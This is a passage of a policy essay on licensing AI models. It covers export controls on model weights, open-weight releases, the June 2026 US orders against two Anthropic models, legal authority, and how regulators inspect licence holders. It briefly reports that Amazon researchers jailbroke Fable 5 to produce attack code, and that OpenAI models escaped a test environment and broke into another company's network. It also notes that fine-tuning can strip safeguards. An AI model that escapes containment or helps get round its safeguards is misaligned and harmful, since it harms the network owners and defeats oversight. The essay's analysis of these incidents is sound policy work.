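A firm's headquarters are easy to check and hard to fake, but they are weak evidence of how the firm behaves. A careful bank in Switzerland, which was not on the list, would have faced a presumption of refusal, while a mediocre firm in Norway would have needed only a compliant data centre. BIS would also have known little about where the weights went, because the exception only required exporters to keep records. Large buyers of chips, by contrast, had to sign a certificate, which the seller sent to BIS.

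The rule did not restrict access through an API, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated remote access itself as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Oddly, a US developer would probably have been refused permission under the rule to send its best model to one hospital in Brazil, but it could have published the weights for everyone in Brazil to download.

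Excluding open weights also made the threshold move. Whenever someone published the weights of a more capable model, the rule stopped controlling closed models of up to about that capability. This makes sense, because there is no point in controlling a model's weights if people can download an equally capable model. But it meant that a foreign developer could loosen US controls by publishing a more capable model.

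The rule took effect in January 2025, with most compliance due on 15 May, according to GAO's *B-337935*. On 13 May the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the responsible under secretary told enforcement officials not to enforce it, and that BIS promised a regulation formalising the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

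The position on weights stayed unclear. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed them. In June 2026, more than a year after the announcement, Mayer Brown still described the rule as under a non-enforcement policy. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, companies must make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. They therefore cannot safely assume that the weights control has been repealed.

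### Why publication breaks a class licence

All three designs depend on the sender knowing who the recipient is. A developer that publishes weights doesn't know who receives them, so it can't check whether recipients have permission, give them the conditions or report their names. It also can't undo the transfer. A cap, an expiry date or a call-in would still apply in law to everyone who used the model, but the regulator would have no list of those users.

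Safeguards don't reliably survive the publication of a model's weights. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, points out that people with the weights can, at little cost, get round a model's built-in protections or change its behaviour with further training. If the regulator tested the model with its safeguards working, the results are weak evidence about the versions people may actually run.

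A class licence can still cover deployments of open-weight models. A shop that downloads a published model for its help desk can register, name the version and comply with the conditions like any other deployer. The release itself doesn't fit a class licence, because the developer has no means of complying with the conditions. A regulator can therefore cover the release only by deciding beforehand that the model is safe enough no matter who uses it.

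After a model is released, the regulator could require websites that host it to take it down, or to show its registration number and conditions to everyone who downloads it. This would reach most ordinary users, who get their models from a few well-known sites, but it would do little to stop someone determined to find a copy elsewhere.

### Whether conditions travel with a model

Many developers already attach conditions to the models they publish, such as a ban on surveillance, so we can check how well these conditions survive when others reuse the models. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. The datasets and models were on Hugging Face and the applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They sorted the licences into categories by the obligations they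 impose and recorded whether each category was still there at the next step.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Chains with at least one item that declares no licence | 62.3% |
| Permissive licences that survive from dataset to application | 95.1% |
| Licences in any category with real obligations that survive from dataset to application | Under 7% |
| AI-specific licences, often with use limits, that survive from model to application | 4.2% |
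| Chains where the model has a licence but the application declares none | 24.9% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to a class licence. For example, the code-writing model StarCoder has an AI-specific licence, but of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 declared one of another type. Copyleft licences, which require anyone who builds on the software to share the result on the same terms, were kept at the same step 39.0% of the time. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for checking copyleft for decades, but no comparable tools exist for use limits on AI models.

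These figures probably overstate how often conditions lose their legal force, because the researchers compared licence labels, not full texts. An application's licence may cover only its own code, while the model keeps its original terms. And an application whose licence drops the model's ban on surveillance may never be used for surveillance. The sample also includes only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and over-represents popular ones. Even so, a developer who reads only an application's label would usually not learn about the model's restrictions, which is a problem for a regulator that relies on labels.

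It's harder to find out whether people keep the conditions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Only about 650,000 had any licence, and 12.1% carried one that restricts how people may use the model. Existing scanners can find code that contains a restricted model, but they are less good at showing what people do with it. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". They also built a tool for writing such licences, which gives them some stake in the licences but little reason to exaggerate how poorly anyone can enforce them.

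Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses), and 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence, which in the researchers' view leaves no legal room for such limits. They add that US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that users can reach only through a link, and that developers of open-weight models usually can't monitor what users do.

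A public class licence would avoid the legal part of this problem. Its conditions would bind users by statute, even if no label reached them, they never clicked "accept", or copyright doesn't protect weights. But users would still have to know about the conditions, and the regulator would still have to find the users. The gauge rule handles this by requiring each sender to pass on the conditions and report the recipient, but nobody is in a position to do both when weights are published.

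### Whether open releases should need a licence

One argument for open weights is that they let more people use and study a model. Researchers can examine a model that its developer would otherwise keep private, and firms in poorer countries can build on it without paying for access. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company. Holding the weights also protects a deployer if its supplier withdraws a model, a protection Cursor lacked when it was about to lose OpenAI's models. CFG admits that there is little direct evidence of the economic value. It cites a study forecasting that open-source software in general will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but that figure is not about AI.

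Releasing model weights openly also helps people learn how dangerous open release is. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made this argument in 2024, in the government's most recent long study of the question. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in future, and argued that a ban would limit the chance to gather more. The agency wanted the government to monitor the risks, set thresholds, and consider measures such as pre-release licensing for models that crossed them.

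The main argument for licensing is that a release is permanent. A regulator that wrongly refuses a safe model can reverse its decision later, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous one. Developers also disagree about what is safe to publish. CFG contrasts Anthropic, which flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 model for possible weapons risks in 2025, with DeepSeek, whose open R1 model scored higher on general benchmarks in July of that year. This comparison is weak evidence, because general benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

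NTIA called the delay between closed models gaining an ability and open models matching it the "policymaking runway". During that time, the government can study the ability in closed models and decide what to do before everyone has it. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. The Corps of Engineers needed more than five months to finalise its latest wetlands permits, so if the delay were that short, a regulator would have to write its rules before closed models gained the ability.

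Open models still trailed closed ones in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, with 58 points. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open models it was compared with. The gap of nearly 12 points doesn't directly show how many months behind open models were, and the gap in a dangerous skill could be larger or smaller.

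The strongest objection to licensing is that one country's rules can't stop releases in another. Alibaba and DeepSeek in China have mainly published their weights, and a US licence would not bind them. NTIA accepted that restrictions depend heavily on international agreement. I think this objection defeats a licence for models that only match what people can already download, because refusing one would leave the model's users worse off and protect nobody. The objection is weaker for a model clearly ahead of every open one, since a refusal would delay a new danger by months or more. US free-speech law might also limit such a licence.

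A regulator could let developers publish a model's weights without individual review if the model is no more capable in dangerous areas than the best one already available, and require an individual licence for any model above that level. Testers should first remove the safeguards and try further training, because users will do both. If the regulator tolerated small excesses, they could add up over several releases, as upgrades could under ControlAI's automatic approval. A fixed ceiling on dangerous abilities would prevent this, and the regulator could raise it deliberately after a foreign release.

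### Derived and distilled models

People often change a model's weights after receiving them, by fine-tuning the model, combining it with another, or storing the weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines (quantisation). A transfer rule that applied only to exact copies would therefore be easy to avoid. Under the Diffusion Rule, further training or quantisation did not remove a model from control if its weights were produced abroad with controlled US chips.

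The rule was more lenient with a closed model built on a published one. According to Perkins Coie, the new version stayed uncontrolled below 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the training. A share of the computing is a reasonable test of whether someone has made a substantially more capable model, but a poor test of safety, because a little training can badly damage safeguards. CFG cites research showing that even well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

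The safer rule would be for a derived model to inherit its parent's exclusions and conditions and have to pass a test to stay in the class. Suppose a group of clinics holds a copy of a reviewed model and fine-tunes it on 5,000 discharge letters. The clinics, or a laboratory working for them, would run the same tests the regulator used on the original and send in the results. If the new version failed, the clinics would go back to the old one. A model that combines two parents should inherit the stricter of its parents' conditions.

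Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a new model on the answers of a more capable one, often called the teacher. No weights move, so none of the three transfer rules applies. Private licences have the same gap. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models come with the terms of the models whose weights they started with, not the teacher's.

Making a distilled model inherit everything from its teacher would go too far, because a small model that learned only to sort emails would be excluded if its teacher could help someone develop a new weapon. The regulator should test the distilled model itself, and ask the developer to name the teacher so that testers know which dangerous abilities to look for. Chae and colleagues want developers to disclose a model's ancestry, and found that they rarely do so in a standard way. A developer that broke the teacher's terms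 of service will not volunteer the teacher's name. The teacher's developer is better placed to spot distillation, because it can see when one customer is collecting millions of answers. A class licence could require it to report that.

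## The US orders of June 2026 and the legal power to license AI models

Rules on transferring model weights do not affect customers of a developer that hosts its own model, because the developer keeps the weights. In June 2026 the US government restricted such customers by treating their use of two Anthropic models as an export. Within 18 days it imposed a licence requirement, exempted a group of approved users, and then withdrew the requirement entirely. It acted through letters to one company, under a 2018 export law.

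### Eighteen days in June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, set up a voluntary arrangement in which a developer may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress.

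On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A person close to the company told Karen Freifeld of Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to particular customers in China, and does not publish them. This letter was far broader, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, because export law counts giving controlled technology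 to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export".

Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to find software flaws and produce code demonstrating an attack.

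The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Spencer Fane says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 blocked. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. Anthropic planned to start restoring Fable 5 the next day, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

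### The partner list as a group authorisation

The exemption of 26 June was like a class licence in that one decision covered many organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that it covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption lifted the requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

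The exemption mattered mainly because it included foreign employees. The first letter had not forbidden Americans to use the models, but few large organisations could promise that all their users were American. If 5% of workers were foreign nationals, a firm with 100 staff drawn at random would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of employing none. Once the exemption covered everyone at a listed organisation, Anthropic could restore access there without checking nationality.

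In other respects the exemption differed from the Corps of Engineers' class licences under section 404(e):

| | Wetlands general permit | Exemption of 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any activity that fits a published description | Organisations named on a list |
| Finding behind it | Activities are similar, and cause minimal harm separately and together | "Appropriate safeguards are in place" |
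| Public involvement | Published proposal, comments and reasons | None; reporters obtained the letter |
| How someone joins | Reads the terms, and sometimes sends a notice | No known procedure |
| Term | Five years at most | No reported end date |
| Withdrawal | After the opportunity for a public hearing | Lutnick may change the list "at any time" |

The test in section 404(e) is hard to apply here because it requires the permitted activities to be similar, and the list named organisations rather than activities. A power company might use Mythos 5 to check its own code while a government agency used it for something different. None of the press accounts mentions a finding about how much harm 100 institutions might do together.

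Officials also said little about how they chose the organisations. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described them as operating and defending critical infrastructure. Semafor reported that the government had worried about earlier Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider. A firm left off the list could guess from this that it needed to be American and important, but could not show that it qualified.

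Choosing recipients by name is sensible for a model that is unusually good at hacking, because the danger depends heavily on who uses it. The radioactive-materials tests also showed how easily a fake company can pass a check that relies on a form. But such a list is a batch of individual approvals issued together. An organisation that is not on it has no description to meet and no form to send, so it has to persuade an official.

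The informal restriction also outlasted the legal one. The letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models, but Anthropic described Mythos 5 as cleared for US organisations and promised to coordinate with the government before expanding access to other partners, including foreign ones (statement summarised by MLex, 2026).

The lasting conditions applied to Anthropic itself. It agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

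Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic no longer needs a licence but must still meet conditions whose detailed terms are not public.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI received no such letter, but it also limited a release. On 26 June, at the government's request, it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

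This affected outsiders in much the same way as the Mythos list, though it was even less formal legally. A firm that wanted GPT-5.6 during those 12 days had no order to challenge, because OpenAI had agreed to the limit. It is doubtful how freely OpenAI agreed, since Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told Congress that companies knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

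The executive order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for designating "covered frontier models", the models the voluntary arrangement applies to. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

There is good reason to keep the benchmark questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. There seems to be less reason to keep the threshold and its consequences secret, and nobody could use a class licence if its boundary were unpublished.

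### For and against acting by letter

The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the jailbreak, and making an ordinary rule takes months. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an administration official told Axios the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause. The official thought the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. A short delay for that purpose is a coherent policy even if other models would soon catch up.

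In July, Kessler defended the process before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the decision to the government's evaluation of the risk, not to a reported phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said that CAISI assesses models and that, unlike a licence application, an is-informed letter doesn't need formal sign-off from other departments. He also expected more rules on frontier releases.

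An incident in July gave some support to the government's worries about models' hacking ability. According to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The incident involved different models and no jailbreak.

Critics replied that the order had done little to improve safety. Anthropic reported that the demonstration found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the demonstration, and some signatories may have depended on its models. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals.

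The choice of target also raised the suspicion that the export order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A separate lawsuit over the blacklisting was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). These facts don't prove retaliation, but a published standard applied to every developer would have made the accusation much harder to sustain.

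The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if the selection process were secret, the excluded party might never find out.

The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but they worried about predictability because customers who fear sudden shutdowns may choose Chinese models instead. As evidence, they mentioned that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though share prices reflect investors' expectations more than customers' decisions.

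Anthropic, the senators and the Center for American Progress all accept that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, so the dispute is mostly about procedure. I think the need for speed justifies the first letter's lack of public notice, if the risk was as serious as Lutnick believed, but not the lack of criteria on 26 June, when officials had had two weeks to write some. In August the senators were still asking what the standards, legal authority and appeal process were, and gave the administration 30 days to reply.

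### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown describes the two legal grounds the first letter relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where an item might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting something that the law controls.

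BIS's published advice suggests that it has no power over remote access. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress in June, would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, but the three opinions are stronger evidence, because a bill shows only what its sponsors believe.

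The government's better argument is that a model's output can amount to a transfer of technology. Ordinary accounting software gives a foreign user accounts, but someone who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards might get working attack code, which looks much more like such a transfer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have meant to address only such outputs. But the licence requirement covered all use by foreign nationals, including harmless requests such as asking for a recipe.

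It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" under the statute, which defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Instructions for making a missile part, for example, count as technology because they are necessary to produce the part. The letter did not identify any item for which the two models were necessary. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights, but Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

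The order's breadth is also a problem, because the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the licence requirement applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. Section 4817 has its own procedure, which includes interagency and public notice steps. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether Lutnick had followed those steps (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's testimony does not settle this, because he compared is-informed letters with licence applications and did not address the section 4817 procedure.

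Most deployers reach a model through an API, so how much of a class licence could rest on export law depends on whether remote use counts as an export. If it doesn't, BIS can license transfers of weights abroad but not API deployments. If it does, BIS could write a class licence for foreign users, but the licence would not cover a US hospital with only American staff.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it in a holding category of the export control list. Every developer could then compare its model with the same text. A shared text is the feature of a class licence that the June letters most obviously lacked.

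### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform with Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It wanted the court to set the order aside and planned to ask for a preliminary injunction against enforcing it, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

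No court ruled on whether the order was legal. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case, days after the government withdrew the order. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, never joined the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working towards a solution. That was probably prudent, since it was negotiating with the people who could restore its products. But if the affected company always negotiates and the order ends within weeks, courts may never rule on such orders. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI (quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

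### Free speech

A licensing law for AI would also face constitutional challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examined these challenges nine months before the June letters. Mark and Scher favour licensing, and they work at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with AI risk.

The closest First Amendment precedent on code is also about export licensing. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. The courts sided with him because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher argue that weights are more like object code, since people don't discuss a model by its individual numbers. They expect courts to protect training algorithms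 but probably not weights. *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

Users have a stronger claim. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that people produce with a language model, as they protect other ways of amplifying human speech. If so, an order that cuts off a model restricts its users' speech even if the weights aren't protected. Legion's lawyers, who draft documents with a model, would be a better test case than Anthropic.

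If the First Amendment applies, a licensing scheme is an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Courts accept one if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal,
- prompt decisions,
- access to judicial review, and
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The June process was prompt, with partial relief after 14 days, but it fell short on the other safeguards. Lutnick published no standards, the letter did not explain its national security concern in detail, and neither the order nor its withdrawal set out an appeal process. A published class licence could meet the need for published standards well. It would also reduce the need for prompt decisions, since most firms would never need an individual decision.

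These safeguards are unnecessary if the scheme is content-neutral, meaning that it regulates how people speak regardless of what they say. Mark and Scher think safety tests aimed at dangerous conduct might qualify. A rule against instructions for making bioweapons probably wouldn't, and would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They take encouragement from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack. I think it would have been hard to show that the order of 12 June was narrowly tailored, because it stopped all foreign use to prevent one kind of misuse.

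### Authority from Congress

Mark and Scher see the lack of a clear statute as a bigger obstacle to licensing than free speech. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, because the Clean Air Act didn't clearly allow it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Because private AI investment exceeded $100 billion in 2024, Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine covers licensing of AI models. They conclude that no existing agency has the power to license them.

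That conclusion fits the June orders, though not perfectly. Congress did authorise controls on emerging technologies, and a court might accept a brief restriction on two models more readily than a permanent system for the whole industry. That distinction gets weaker the more routine the letters become.

The existing powers are also poorly divided between agencies. CAISI can test models but belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets voluntary standards and can't penalise anyone. BIS can require export licences but, according to Kessler, relies on CAISI to assess the models. Mark and Scher also reject the Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 AI order relied on, as a basis for licensing, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict products on safety grounds.

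A class licence needs this statutory basis as much as an individual licence does. Section 404(e) of the Clean Water Act expressly lets the Corps issue general permits, and the Act also prohibits discharges without a permit. An AI statute would need both the power to issue class licences and a prohibition on unlicensed deployment. Without the prohibition, deployers wouldn't need permission, and a class licence would be only advisory.

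Congress would also have to deal with delay. Mark and Scher describe up to 90 days of White House review for a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days for the final rule. Together these steps could take 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting. If AI task length doubles every four months, it would grow almost fourfold in that time. Congress can exempt an agency from these steps, and courts sometimes allow agencies to skip public comment for good cause, such as an emergency. It would be sensible to use such an exemption to let the regulator quickly update the list of approved models or exclude a dangerous one, while still putting the main conditions through public comment.

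### Bills in Congress and a British clause

Two of the four House members who questioned Lutnick, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, also back the FRONTIER Act, which was still under revision in December 2026. The Act's test for an emergency order is imminent catastrophic risk, and the Fable 5 jailbreak, as Anthropic described it, would hardly have met that test.

The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict models to be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It names the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at parts of this. The states have moved away from shutdown powers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan omit the shutdown provision that was in California's vetoed SB 1047. California, New York and Illinois have approved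 laws that rely mainly on developers publishing their safety plans. Such laws don't require developers to get permission, so a class licence would have nothing to simplify.

Britain may get a statutory power first. In October 2026 the government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Elle Smith's critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier.

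The clause would work in the opposite direction to US export law, by reaching a foreign developer through its customers in Britain. Parliament would enact it, so the government would not have to stretch an older statute, as Lutnick arguably did. But Smith objects that the government added it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving probably one day, Monday 26 October, for real scrutiny.

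She also fears that regulation will delay access to the best models, and cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the US, 7% of model releases came late or not at all to the UK, and 11% to the EU. Those figures predate the clause and don't show how much of the delay regulation caused. They still give a developer's customers a reason to want the tests and deadlines in writing, because an electricity company can't know from a broad power to inspect which models it may safely build on.

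## Monitoring, suspension and revocation

A regulator has to enforce a class licence against firms it has never reviewed and, where cover is automatic, may not know by name. It therefore needs ways to learn when a firm is breaking the conditions.

### Where news of a breach comes from

Much of the information has to come from the licence's users. EPA's general permit for industrial stormwater covers rain that runs off places such as scrapyards and factories, and each site takes its own samples. According to the National Academies' *Improving the EPA Multi-Sector General Permit for Industrial Stormwater Discharges* (2019), an outside laboratory typically analyses them. The operator certifies the results, reports them online and keeps the laboratory's paperwork for inspectors. An AI deployer could likewise run a fixed set of test questions every quarter and file the score. Self-reporting is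 cheap, but firms can make mistakes or invent scores.

Outsiders sometimes notice problems before the licence holder does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Nuclear Material Events Database accepts reports from people who hold no licence, such as a scrap dealer who finds a gauge in a load of metal. With AI deployments, the outsider might be a customer who got dangerous advice or a company whose website an AI agent broke into.

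A developer that hosts its model can also log every request. If a class allows assistants to read records but not change them, the host can search its logs for commands that change records and check thousands of deployments at once. The logs also contain private messages from customers and patients, so the regulator should ask the host to run the search and hand over only the matches. The host has a commercial reason to overlook a large customer's breach, so officials should occasionally send a forbidden command from a test account and see whether the host reports it. Logs can't show what the deployer's own software did with the model's answer, and a downloaded model may have no host.

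### How many inspections are enough

Random inspections cover some of these gaps. Suppose 1% of users break the rules. Each inspection has a 99% chance of landing on a firm that complies, so the chance that n inspections find no offender is 0.99^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the regulator needs

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 inspections. The size of the class hardly matters. For 20,000 users the exact figure is 296, and for a million it is 299. At eight hours each, the allowance used earlier for checking an AI product, 299 inspections would take about one and a half reviewers a year.

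Inspecting 299 firms a year is enough to detect a problem but not to stop it. If 1% of a class of 20,000 firms are breaking a condition, those inspections would find three of the 200 offenders on average. Each offender has about a 1.5% chance of a visit that year. If breaking the condition saves a firm $2,000 a year, the fine has to exceed about $134,000 to make a firm that considers only money comply. Few regulators would fine a corner shop that much, so there is good reason to add cheaper checks such as log searches.

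The calculation also assumes that inspectors detect every breach by the users they inspect. If they miss half, the regulator needs 598 inspections. If only one user in 1,000 breaks the rules, it needs 2,995 even if they miss none. Random inspection is close to useless for rare but disastrous breaches.

Inspections that follow up complaints usually find more offenders per visit than random checks do. But a regulator that visits only suspects can't tell how the rest of the class is behaving, so it should also make a few hundred random visits.

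### Lost gauges

The general licence for gauges that contain radioactive material dates from 1959. Each device was safe enough for untrained people to use, so for decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not regularly contact or inspect the firms that had them. When it checked a sample between 1984 and 1986, about 15% of the firms could not account for all their devices, and many did not know the rules, according to its *Requirements for Those Who Possess Certain Industrial Devices Containing Byproduct Material* (1999). Some of the missing devices may still have been on the firms' premises.

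Other lost gauges ended up in scrap metal. The steel industry told the NRC that melting one by accident had cost between $10 million and $24 million at mills with electric furnaces, and could cost more than $100 million at a large integrated mill. The mills and their insurers paid these costs, not the firms that had lost the gauges, which held their licences free of charge.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a register in 1991 but abandoned it for lack of resources. Its *Requirements for Certain Generally Licensed Industrial Devices Containing Byproduct Material* (2000) introduced annual registration, 14 years after the sampling ended. The rule applied to about 4,300 of the agency's 40,000 general licensees, those with the riskier devices. Each must name a person responsible for knowing the rules, and the NRC expected to charge about $450 a year.

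The NRC sends firms forms filled in from its records, and the firms correct them. An AI regulator could fill in its forms from the host's customer list. Deployers would then have to explain any corrections, which officials could use to decide what to investigate.

During the first round of registration, the NRC normally did not punish firms for breaches they found and reported themselves, as long as they fixed the problem, but it could still punish wilful breaches. New Jersey supported the amnesty because the state had to search large amounts of rubbish when people got rid of gauges in a hurry. *Base Civil Penalties for Loss, Abandonment, or Improper Transfer or Disposal*, an NRC policy statement, set the lowest base penalty for losing or dumping a device at $6,000. The agency wanted fines to reflect what a firm saved by not disposing of the device properly.

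Both rules predate the first full cycle of registration, so they are not evidence of whether registration reduced losses. But they show that a regulator can run a class licence for a quarter of a century before learning how well people comply with it.

### Stormwater permits in California

The record for water pollution is worse, and more detailed. From 2001 to 2005 the consultancy Tetra Tech made 1,848 unannounced inspections of sites under California's general permit for industrial stormwater. Naeser, Slamal and Weglinski (2006), in *Assessment Report on Tetra Tech's Support of California's Industrial Stormwater Program*, give these results:

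| Finding | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 415 | 22% |
| Faulty paperwork and minor problems in the yard | 980 | 53% |
| Potential threat to water quality | 329 | 18% |
| Visited but not inspected, for example because the site had closed | 89 | 5% |

Regulators chose the sites, and some concentrated on trades they worried about, such as car dismantlers. The 22% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole state, although Naeser and colleagues use it as one. The National Academies' *Urban Stormwater Management in the United States* lists an audit of large construction sites around Los Angeles in which 40% had deficient paperwork and 30% had inadequate erosion and sediment controls.

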